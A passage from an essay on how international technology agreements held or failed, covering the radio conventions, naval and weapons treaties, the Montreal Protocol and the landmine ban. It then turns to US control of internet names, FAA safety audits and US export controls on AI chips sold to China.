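CoCom closed in 1994, after its main target had ceased to exist. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, and members cannot veto each other's sales. It decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates to the control lists.

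## Agreements that no single power could dictate

CoCom's members could keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc because they made most of it. In the early 1900s, Guglielmo Marconi's radio companies also tried to shut out their rivals, but failed because too many governments objected. The radio rules that followed were among several technology agreements that no state was strong enough to dictate. These agreements differ in how members could check on each other and in what a country lost by leaving, which helps explain why some have lasted better than others.

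### Marconi's radio network

Marconi's companies built shore stations in the main seafaring countries and leased radio sets to ships. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) explains that the companies ordered these stations not to handle messages from ships without Marconi equipment, except in emergencies. A shipowner who chose another make would have few stations to talk to, so every new Marconi station made rival sets less useful.

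In early 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, was sailing home from the United States on the *Deutschland* and tried to radio his thanks to President Roosevelt. The Marconi station at Nantucket refused the message because the ship used a German radio set. The emperor told his government to seek international control of radio, and a first conference met in Berlin in 1903. Britain and Italy, where Marconi's company was strongest, would not endorse its draft.

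A second Berlin conference, with 27 countries, produced a convention in November 1906. Marconi's network gave Britain an advantage, but Britain could not control the stations on other countries' coasts, which those governments could license or close. Germany and the United States could not make Britain break its contracts with Marconi. At later conferences, no country could have more than six votes, however many colonies it had.

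The conference's main rule was that shore stations and ships must exchange messages whatever equipment they used. *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906) describes how the American delegation secured its adoption. Opponents claimed that different systems could not communicate well, and the Americans replied that their navy was already using eight of them together. The conference adopted the rule unchanged but let a government exempt some stations if it opened others nearby that served everyone. Italy signed on the condition that it would not ratify until its contracts with Marconi ended or it could renegotiate them.

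The United States also wanted a rule requiring ships to answer each other. A British delegate promised to fight this "tooth and nail", then offered to accept it only for messages about saving life and property. The Americans refused the compromise and won the vote almost unanimously, and Britain then nearly left the conference. The delegates moved the rule into a separate agreement to keep Britain there. According to the Navy Department's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907), Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign that agreement. Tower was reporting on his own delegation's success and may have exaggerated its role, but the separate agreement shows that a majority could not bind Britain just by outvoting it.

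Compliance was easy to verify, because a ship would know at once if a station had refused its message. A country could leave with a year's notice, and the convention would continue without it. But the remaining members could then set their own terms for messages from that country's ships, or refuse them, except for distress calls.

The United States soon felt the effects of staying outside the convention. Radio companies had persuaded the Senate not to ratify it, although American delegates had fought for it. By 1911, Howeth recounts, a naval officer was complaining that foreign stations accepted messages from American ships "through courtesy only". The members then withdrew their invitation to the United States to attend the next conference. The Senate took up the convention again in February 1912 and approved it in early April, shortly before the *Titanic* sank. The members then renewed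 the invitation. Exclusion was probably not the only reason the Senate changed its position, since Howeth also describes business interests losing influence in Congress after the 1910 elections.

When the conference met in London that June, Britain, Italy and Japan accepted the rule for ships, according to the Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy*. Evidence at the *Titanic* inquiries had suggested that ships with Marconi sets normally talked only to each other, and the company now gave up that policy. The ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (London, 1912)* records "absolute recognition" of the principle that all stations should communicate. Once its rivals accepted all messages, a station gained little by refusing them, so the rule then worked much like a coordination rule.

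### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building battleships that they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building for ten years and scrap many of the ships they had. He suggested a ratio of 10:10:6 for their fleets. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes this offer as an "anchor" for the bargaining that followed.

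Japan wanted 7 tons of capital ships for every 10 American tons, instead of 6. Hughes could hold out because American codebreakers were reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation and had learned that Japan would accept 6 if it had to. The final ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan was 5:5:3.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ships to scrap or cancel** | 30 | 23 | 17 |
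| **Their approximate tonnage** | 820,000 | 605,000 | 435,000 |
| **Large warships kept at first** | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| **Eventual limit in tons** | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

The tonnage in the second row counts unfinished ships at their planned size. France and Italy accepted limits of 175,000 tons each.

The United States was rich enough to outbuild Britain and Japan, but Congress did not want to pay for a naval race and Britain was deep in debt, so the three were close to parity in practice. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet.

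The weaker side also changed the terms. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap. *Smaller Navies*, a press report of the time, explains that the United States was then allowed to finish two ships and Britain to build two, to preserve the ratio. Japan also got a freeze on American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant there despite its smaller fleet. It also argues that Hughes agreed because he expected Congress to refuse to fund big bases on Guam and in the Philippines.

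The treaty reproduced in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) did not provide for inspectors. Members had to tell each other when they began and finished a replacement ship, and give its weight and main dimensions. They hardly needed further checks, because a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, often in a busy port, and was useless until it went to sea. Scrapping was also easy to see. Within six months, a navy had to remove a condemned ship's guns and either its armour or its engines, and within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

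The weight of ships was harder to check than their number. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went into a British dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. The treaty also limited only the size of each cruiser, not how many a navy could have, so a new race to build them began, and the powers had to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930.

Many Japanese naval officers had never accepted the ratio. The 1930 treaty, which put new limits on Japan's cruisers, strengthened their campaign against the ratio. That November, a nationalist shot the prime minister who had approved the treaty. Japan seized Manchuria the next year, despite American and British objections.

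On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito called for an end to the treaty's ratio and said it was "inadmissible" for the treaty to continue. The Press Association's *Naval Treaty Denounced* reported him as saying that Japan would discard half its navy if all three countries accepted the same maximum. A draft reply from the State Department contrasted "equality of armament" with "equality of security". The United States had two oceans to defend. If each country had 300,000 tons of ships and the United States kept half of its tonnage in the Atlantic, Japan would have a two-to-one advantage in the Pacific.

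Japan faced no formal penalty for leaving the treaty. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State*, acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. One member's notice ended the treaty for everybody two years later, so the only consequence for Japan was that its rivals could build again. That consequence turned out to be serious. In 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, roughly four times the battleship tonnage the treaty had allowed Japan. But these ships would take years to build, and Japan went to war before most were ready.

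### Germ weapons without inspectors, chemical weapons with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and possession of germ weapons. The United States had already given up its own in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to find a cheap alternative. Neither superpower could force the other to disarm, and the Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, so the treaty did not provide for any. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

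The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It created a network of supposedly civilian institutes, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too. The convention did not provide for inspections, so he had no good way to find out that it was not.

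Members of the germ weapons treaty spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, and Wasil and colleagues report that it worried about exposing companies' confidential information. This is a milder form of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal too much. Inspections would also have been hard to design, because a vaccine laboratory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory and can get rid of a dangerous culture quickly. The historian Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The same seems true of the germ weapons treaty.

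The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 was a more demanding agreement. The United States and Russia held nearly all of the stocks that members would declare, and each wanted to be sure the other destroyed its share. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention requires every member to give up the weapon. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits chemical plants and watches countries destroy their weapons. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, at as little as 12 hours' notice, though none did in the convention's first 25 years.

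A country that stays out of the convention, or leaves it, also loses trade, because members may not sell it certain chemicals or buy them from it. The prospect of losing trade helped bring in the United States. Its chemical companies, which had worked with the negotiators, warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate did not ratify the convention. The Senate ratified it in April 1997, days before it took effect. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

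Syria, by contrast, joined in 2013 under military threat. That August, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria avoid the strikes by giving up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes and let foreign ships take them away. The convention was negotiated among its founders but partly imposed on a later member, like the Achaean League in Hume's essay.

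Syria had not declared everything. Its air force used sarin again in April 2017, killing around 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. OPCW members gave their own inspectors the power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. They had never done this to a member before, but it was a mild punishment for gassing civilians. More thorough disarmament became possible only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors in.

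Comparing the two treaties is about as close as history comes to a test of inspections, but it is an imperfect test because the chemical convention took effect after the Cold War, when Russia was poorer and more open than the Soviet Union had been. Inspectors also missed things. Russia told them that it had destroyed its stocks, but in 2018 its agents used a nerve agent, Novichok, against a former spy in England. Still, nobody has found a member of the chemical convention running anything similar to the enormous germ weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran for almost two decades as a member of the biological one.

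Some restraint doesn't depend on inspectors. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst whose work appears in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, argues that fear of retaliation does more to prevent violations than a treaty does. In the Second World War, Japan used gas against China, which had none, but not against enemies who could reply in kind. Syria's use of chemical weapons against rebels and civilians who had none also fits his argument. Scharre also finds that total bans work better than complicated rules about how a weapon may be used, because "no gas" is a limit that both sides can recognise without discussing it.

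### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC use in rich countries. Members later agreed to end CFC use by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

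The United States and the European Community made most of the world's CFCs, but neither could protect the ozone layer alone, because CFCs released anywhere spread around the world. China and India used few CFCs at the time, but they had more than a third of the world's population and expected to build a great many refrigerators.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), discusses American government estimates from the 1980s that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had made the same cuts alone, so it had good reason to act whatever others did, like the state with the huge merchant fleet in the example of the naval patrols. But most of the possible benefit depended on other countries.

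Negotiators used trade restrictions to get countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Later, they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and buying refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs from them. Suppose a country earns 10 by making refrigerators with CFCs, 6 of it from exports to members, and would have to spend 4 on switching to a substitute. It would be left with 4 if it stayed out and 6 if it joined.

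| | Country stays out | Country joins |
|---|---|---|
| **No trade limits** | 10 | 6 |
| **Trade limits** | 4 | 6 |
| **Trade limits and a payment of 4** | 4 | 10 |

Without trade limits, the country would stay out and let others protect the ozone layer. The limits make it join but leave it 4 worse off than before, not counting any benefit from the ozone layer itself. This is like Gruber's case of a follower that joins because others have taken away the status quo. A payment of 4 to the country would offset its loss.

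That is roughly how the protocol developed. China and India refused to join on the original terms, even though those terms gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990, rich countries agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also won half the seats on the committee that runs the fund.

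The protocol was partly coercive. Its trade limits were meant to make staying out worse, and the countries that joined later had not written them. The pressure was strong enough that Taiwan, which could not join because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, followed the rules anyway to keep its trade. But the countries most able to undermine the agreement got its terms changed before they joined. Small countries with little to export and no such leverage came closer to having the terms imposed on them, although they also received payments.

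Barrett thinks the trade limits were the most important part of the protocol's design. He argues that the threat to impose them was believable because doing so benefited members by keeping CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. But most poorer countries joined after both the trade limits and the payments were in place, so it is hard to separate their effects. Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper than manufacturers had feared, which made complying easier for members than they had expected.

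Members of the Montreal Protocol report each year how much of the controlled gases they make, import and export. These reports can leave out illegal production, but scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make foam. China closed illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

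A member can leave with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but it would then face the same trade limits as any non-member. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and none has left. Together they have stopped using about 99 percent of the substances the protocol lists.

### The landmine ban

In the mid-1990s anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, were killing or maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after a war had ended. Negotiations in Geneva, where every government had to agree, produced only restrictions. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa a year later to sign a total ban, whether or not the major powers joined. The United States entered the talks late and asked for an exception for South Korea's border with the North. The other delegations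 refused, and 122 countries signed the ban in December 1997 without the United States.

Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. These powers could not stop other countries from banning mines, and those countries could not make them join. The treaty still influenced some outsiders. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines, and legal international trade in them practically ended. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. They must report on their stocks, but AI Safety Fundamentals notes that there is no inspection system.

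A member can leave by giving six months' notice, and other countries don't have to reduce their trade with it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They border Russia, which was not bound by the treaty and had laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed much less likely, and Finland had then destroyed about a million mines that it may now want to replace.

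Ukraine could not leave the treaty during the war, because a member that is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. It had already received American mines in late 2024, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. Several members objected but could do little else.

### Why some agreements held better than others

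| | Balance of power | Verification | Penalty for leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radio convention** | Each state controls its own coast | A refused ship knows at once | Others may refuse its messages | Rule became universal |
| **Naval treaty** | Three rivals, none willing to pay for dominance | Notices and spies | Rivals may build | Ended after Japan gave notice |
| **Germ weapons treaty** | Two superpowers | None | None | Huge secret Soviet breach |
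| **Chemical weapons treaty** | Two large stockpiles | Inspectors | Loss of some chemical trade | Declared stocks destroyed, some breaches |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Two main producers, two large future users | Reports and air monitoring | Loss of trade | Near-complete phase-out |
| **Landmine ban** | Large powers outside | Members' own reports | Criticism | Five members left |

The balance of power explains why these agreements had to be negotiated and who won concessions, but it does not explain their different results very well. No state could dictate terms in any of the six cases, yet some agreements worked much better than others. Changes in the threats a member faces, or in its ambitions, matter more. Such changes led the Baltic states, Finland and Poland to leave the landmine ban, and Japan to abandon the naval treaty.

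The penalty for leaving is the best guide to whether members stay. Countries outside the radio convention and the Montreal Protocol immediately lost something useful, and almost everyone joined. When Japan and Finland left their agreements, Japan could expect only a slow response from rival shipyards, and Finland only criticism. The germ weapons treaty has no penalty for leaving, yet no wave of countries has left it, because a state that can cheat unnoticed has no need to leave. The Soviet Union could build germ weapons in secret and remained a member throughout, whereas Japan gave notice because it could not have hidden the construction of a battleship fleet.

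Verification therefore seems to determine how a dissatisfied member behaves, and the penalty determines whether that behavior leaves it worse off. Verification achieves little without a serious penalty, as Syria shows. Inspectors there established what the government had done but could not stop it from doing more.

Six cases are too few to settle this, and the two most successful agreements, on radio and ozone, also required the smallest sacrifices. A company had to answer more calls and manufacturers had to replace a gas, while the other treaties required states to give up weapons they might one day need to survive. A modest penalty may have been enough for radio and ozone only because the temptation was modest too. The chemical convention is the most useful case here because it combined a weapons ban with a trade penalty, but by the 1990s most armies did not value chemical weapons highly.

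Outsiders are also easier to penalise in some fields than in others. Members could refuse messages from ships, or refrigerators from countries, outside the agreement with little harm to themselves. For most weapons, members have nothing comparable to withhold. If a state leaves, the obvious response is for the remaining members to build the weapon again too, which ends the agreement.

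## Control by one country that others came to accept

Hume claimed that people come to see a ruler's power as rightful if it lasts long enough. The Treaty of Versailles was hardly a test of this, because its enforcers gave up within seventeen years. Two arrangements run by the United States lasted longer. Until 2016 the American government had the final say over the internet's master list of names, and since 1992 it has judged how well other countries regulate their airlines. Both are easier tests of Hume's claim than a conquest would be, because the United States forced nobody to use the internet or fly to the United States.

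### The root zone

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. A computer looking for a site whose name ends in .fr must first learn which servers handle .fr. A file called the *root zone* lists these servers for every ending, including .com, .org and the country codes. Root servers around the world keep copies of it. Whoever edits the file can add new endings, and can give a country's ending to a new operator or delete it. Deletion would eventually make the sites under that ending unreachable by name.

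The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* explains that no law gave the United States this power. The Defense Department had paid for the network that grew into the internet, and government contractors ran the main parts of the naming system. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept the lists of names and numbers. Network Solutions, a company that Verisign later bought, edited the root zone file.

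In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight root servers to copy the file from his computer instead of the company's, and all eight did. He had not altered the file and called the change a test, but he reversed it when a White House adviser told him to. Postel had no legal power over the operators, who had followed him because they trusted him. American control also depended on their cooperation, since they could have switched to another file at any time.

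Later that year the US government handed management of names to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new non-profit in California. Its board takes advice from engineers, companies, user groups and governments. But the United States still had to approve every change to the root zone before Verisign made it, though the Congressional Research Service reports that the government never refused one.

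### Demands for United Nations control

American officials had planned to give up oversight of the internet's domain name system by September 2000, but in 2005 the government announced that it would keep this role indefinitely. At United Nations summits in 2003 and 2005, countries including China, Brazil and Iran argued that no single government should have such power, and the European Union also asked for shared oversight. The summits left American control in place and created a yearly forum that could discuss the internet but not decide anything.

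The United States could influence ICANN without formally refusing a change. In August 2005, after thousands of public complaints, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed web address ending for pornography sites. ICANN had been close to approving it but rejected it in 2007. Other governments had also objected, so American pressure may not have been decisive. ICANN approved .xxx in 2011, after an independent panel found that the rejection had gone against ICANN's own policies.

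Opposition to the American role persisted. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 countries supported a larger role in internet matters for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The next year Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the United States spied on internet traffic. The spying did not depend on control of the root zone, but it made the United States look unsuited to be a neutral guardian. In October 2013 the internet's main technical organisations called for an arrangement in which all governments took part as equals.

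Five months later the United States announced that it would give up its role. Strickling (2016), in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom*, told senators that the government's part in approving changes was "largely clerical" and gave it no control over ICANN's decisions. He said other governments were nevertheless using that role to justify their demands for UN control. Strickling was defending his own department's plan, and his account of it as the last step in a policy that both parties had followed since 1997 leaves out the decision of 2005.

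The United States refused to accept any plan that would replace it with a government or an intergovernmental body. ICANN's participants spent two years working out the details. They gave themselves the power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors, which the American government had never been able to do. Governments would still mainly advise, and the board could reject their advice if 60 percent of its members agreed, even when no government had objected to it. Almost 30 of the 89 countries that had signed the treaty in Dubai supported the plan.

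Critics in Congress feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence over the internet, and four American states sued to stop the transfer. A judge denied their request, and the US government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. Huston (2016), in *NANOG 68*, observed that no single government now had a unique relationship with this part of the internet.

### What influence the United States kept

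ICANN is still a California corporation, so American courts can give it orders. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran tried to seize .ir, Iran's internet domain, from ICANN as compensation. A US federal appeals court refused to allow the seizure in August 2016, partly because of the harm to other people who relied on .ir.

The United States has more power over names under .com, because Verisign runs .com from Virginia. In June 2021 the American government seized about three dozen websites that it linked to Iran and its allies, including the site of the state broadcaster Press TV. The site soon came back under .ir, which Iran runs.

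ICANN has also turned down a request that would have hurt an American rival. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain endings from the root zone. ICANN refused within days, saying its job was to keep the internet working.

Private control sometimes worked against the United States. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the American government deliberately left internet standards to private organisations. One of them, the Internet Engineering Task Force, later rejected an American request to change its standards to make lawful interception easier.

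### How the United States audits foreign aviation regulators

In aviation, countries negotiated the rules long before the United States began to enforce them abroad. Delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago in late 1944. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely and Britain wanted an international body to share out routes, but neither got its way. The delegates did agree to set common safety standards through what became the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Each country would regulate its own airlines, and the others would recognise its licences if its rules met the minimum standards. Each also kept the right to decide which foreign airlines could run scheduled flights to its airports.

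For decades nobody systematically checked whether regulators met the standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then began visiting countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. It made the programme permanent in August 1992, after trial visits to 12 countries (FAA, 2016).

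The audit covers a country's regulator rather than its airlines. Inspectors check whether the country has adequate aviation laws and detailed rules, and whether the regulator has enough money, qualified staff and technical guidance. They also check whether it licenses airlines properly, keeps inspecting them and gets problems fixed. The FAA puts countries that pass in Category 1 and those that fail in Category 2, and has published the results since 1994.

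Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines have to stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. They may still add flights to the Category 2 country, so a failed audit can help them take business from that country's airlines. This gives other countries a reason to suspect the FAA's motives, even when its findings are correct.

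### Whether the audits improved compliance

In April 2009, 79 countries passed the FAA's safety assessment (Category 1) and 22 failed (Category 2), according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). By April 2025, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed few countries as failing, among them Bangladesh and a group of small Caribbean states. The two lists are not directly comparable, because since 2013 the FAA has dropped countries whose airlines no longer fly to the United States.

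The histories of individual countries are more informative.

| | Downgraded | Restored | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mexico** | July 2010 | December 2010 | 4 months |
| **India** | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months |
| **Mexico, again** | May 2021 | September 2023 | Almost 28 months |
| **Israel** | December 2008 | November 2012 | Almost 4 years |
| **Indonesia** | April 2007 | August 2016 | Over 9 years |

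All these countries eventually improved enough to pass. The table gives some evidence that countries improve faster when the penalty is heavier, since Mexico's airlines had the most flights to lose and Indonesia's had none. Israel is an exception, because it improved slowly even though its largest airline relied heavily on American routes. Mexico's second failure also suggests that a regulator's standards may fall again after the penalty is lifted.

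These before-and-after ratings cannot show what a country would have done without the audit. Huttler, Mullick and colleagues note that India, for example, had been consulting the FAA for years before its downgrade. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found that countries' compliance with ICAO standards was related to their fatality rates, but it did not test the American audits. A better test would compare the safety records of countries the FAA downgraded with those of similar countries whose airlines never flew to the United States.

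### Can a leading state bind itself?

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what a state should do when it wins a great war and is far stronger than every other state. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to build an order they will accept. The others will hesitate to join such an order if they expect the leader to dominate or abandon them later. Ikenberry argues that the leader can persuade them to join by binding itself to institutions that limit how it may use its power. In return, the others commit themselves to an order that suits the leader and may outlast its advantage.

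Suppose a leader and its partners have 100 to divide each year. While the leader is strong, it can take 80, but it spends 10 forcing its partners to comply and they lose 10 by resisting. That leaves 70 for the leader and 10 for them. Ten years later the leader has declined and can take only half, so with the same losses each side ends up with 40.

| | Leader, first decade | Others, first decade | Leader, later | Others, later |
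|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domination** | 70 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| **Binding rules** | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If the rules fix the division at 60 to 40, the leader gives up 10 a year at first but later gains 20 a year. The others gain 30 a year at first and lose nothing later, so they have no reason to wait for the leader to decline before they sign.

The leader could take 70 in any year of the first decade, and the others have to believe that it won't. Ikenberry thinks a democracy can make such a promise more convincingly, because other governments can follow its debates and lobby its politicians. His main example is the United States after 1945, when it set up NATO and many other institutions. He thinks a similar bargain was possible in 1919 but failed largely because of Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and other mistakes.

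In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange with Jervis and Nau, the political scientist Randall Schweller replies as a realist that an institution cannot be both independent of a strong state and able to bind it. A strong state that controls the institution can use it to bind weaker states without being bound itself, while one that does not control the institution can ignore it. He thinks American allies stayed loyal after the Cold War because they believed the United States meant them no harm.

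Robert Jervis agrees that institutions rarely stop a powerful state once its leaders have decided to break the rules. But he argues that institutions can influence what those leaders want before they reach that point. Officials get used to working with other governments, and some groups at home come to depend on the arrangement. For example, the GATT lowered tariffs, which increased trade and the number of people who wanted trade to stay open.

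Recent American policy supports Schweller more than Ikenberry on whether the leading country stays bound by the order it leads. In an interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), Ikenberry himself said that the American government was actively trying to undermine the order it had led for 80 years. He still expects most of the order's institutions to survive, because countries such as Canada and Japan want to keep them. Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, is more doubtful because he thinks international rules depend crucially on a leading power able and willing to enforce them.

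The transfer of the root zone partly fits Ikenberry's argument. The United States gave up a formal power and gained support for private control of the internet, which it already wanted. But a realist could fairly object that it had never used that power, gave it up to prevent an outcome it feared, and kept its courts' authority over ICANN. The United States has bound itself less in aviation. The FAA judges other countries by standards those countries helped to write, but no outside body can overturn its ratings.

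### Why other countries went along

| | Internet names | Aviation audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness** | A name leads to the same place everywhere | Safer flights and access to American passengers |
| **Share in decisions** | Small for other governments, larger for private groups after 2016 | Countries set the standards together, but the FAA alone gives the rating |
| **American restraint** | No refusals, then an end to formal approval | Shared standards and a way back to Category 1 |
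| **Alternative** | A separate root zone | Other routes, or flights by another country's airline |

Countries used the American-run root zone because it was useful and had no good alternative. A country could have set up its own root zone, but its users might then have reached different sites from everyone else under the same names. Countries keep coordination rules of this kind even when they resent whoever chose them, so their use of the root zone does not show that they thought American control was right. They relied on it more each year, yet opposition to that control was stronger in 2012 than in 1998.

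When the United States gave up its power to approve changes to the internet's root zone in 2016, other countries had a chance to break away, but they kept using the same root zone. This is good evidence that they valued a common system. It is weaker evidence that they had accepted American authority, which had just ended. In 2019 Russia passed a law to build a national naming system that could work if the country were cut off, so at least one government still wanted a fallback.

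Having a say in decisions seems to have mattered more in aviation. A country that failed an American audit could object to being judged by the United States, but it had already agreed to the standards. In 1999 ICAO began mandatory audits of its members, including the United States. The European Union has published its own list of banned airlines since 2006. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) describes a report that credited the list with encouraging foreign airlines to cooperate in safety checks.

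Other regulators' trust in the FAA was also conditional. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, China and the European Union grounded the model in March 2019 before the FAA did. European regulators later insisted on reviewing Boeing's changes themselves. After almost thirty years of American audits, many governments had accepted outside checks on a country's aviation regulator without accepting that the United States should always make the final decision.

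## How governments use power to control AI abroad

A failed American aviation audit matters little to a country whose airlines don't fly to the United States. American controls on artificial intelligence reach further, because companies everywhere train and run AI models on specialised chips from very few suppliers. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the best ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them with printing machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Each stage is a *chokepoint*, a part of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny others access. The chips and the data centres that house them provide computing power, or *compute*.

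The United States uses these chokepoints to limit China's compute. The European Union has less power over chips, but it can set conditions for companies that want to sell AI to its 450 million people.

### Licences to sell chips to China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. The requirement also applies to foreign manufacturers. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a chip made in Taiwan needs an American licence if the factory used certain American technology, as every leading chip factory does.

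The 2022 controls applied to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on some chips and kept selling them to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS responded a year later with a test based on computing power per area of chip, and widened its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop resale. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to pass the new test.

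| | What BIS did | Best Nvidia chip China could then buy legally |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Required licences for the A100 and H100 | H800, with slower connections |
| **October 2023** | Changed the test to catch the H800 | H20 |
| **April 2025** | Required licences for the H20 | Only weaker chips |
| **July 2025** | Agreed to license the H20 | H20 |
| **January 2026** | Began to judge H200 applications case by case | H200 |

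Nvidia's H200 chip is more than six times as powerful as its H20, as measured by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling the H200 to China. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

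Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for these chip sales to China, arguing that shutting American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. On this view, the United States can later influence a customer that depends on American chips more easily than one that has learned to do without them. Opponents object that computing power is Chinese developers' main shortage, so each sale gives up some of the current American advantage in return for influence that the United States may never use.

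China did not want to depend that heavily on American chips. Its government held up large-scale imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips, and about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter. It then announced that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes a Georgetown University researcher who said that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

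### Pressure on the Netherlands and Japan

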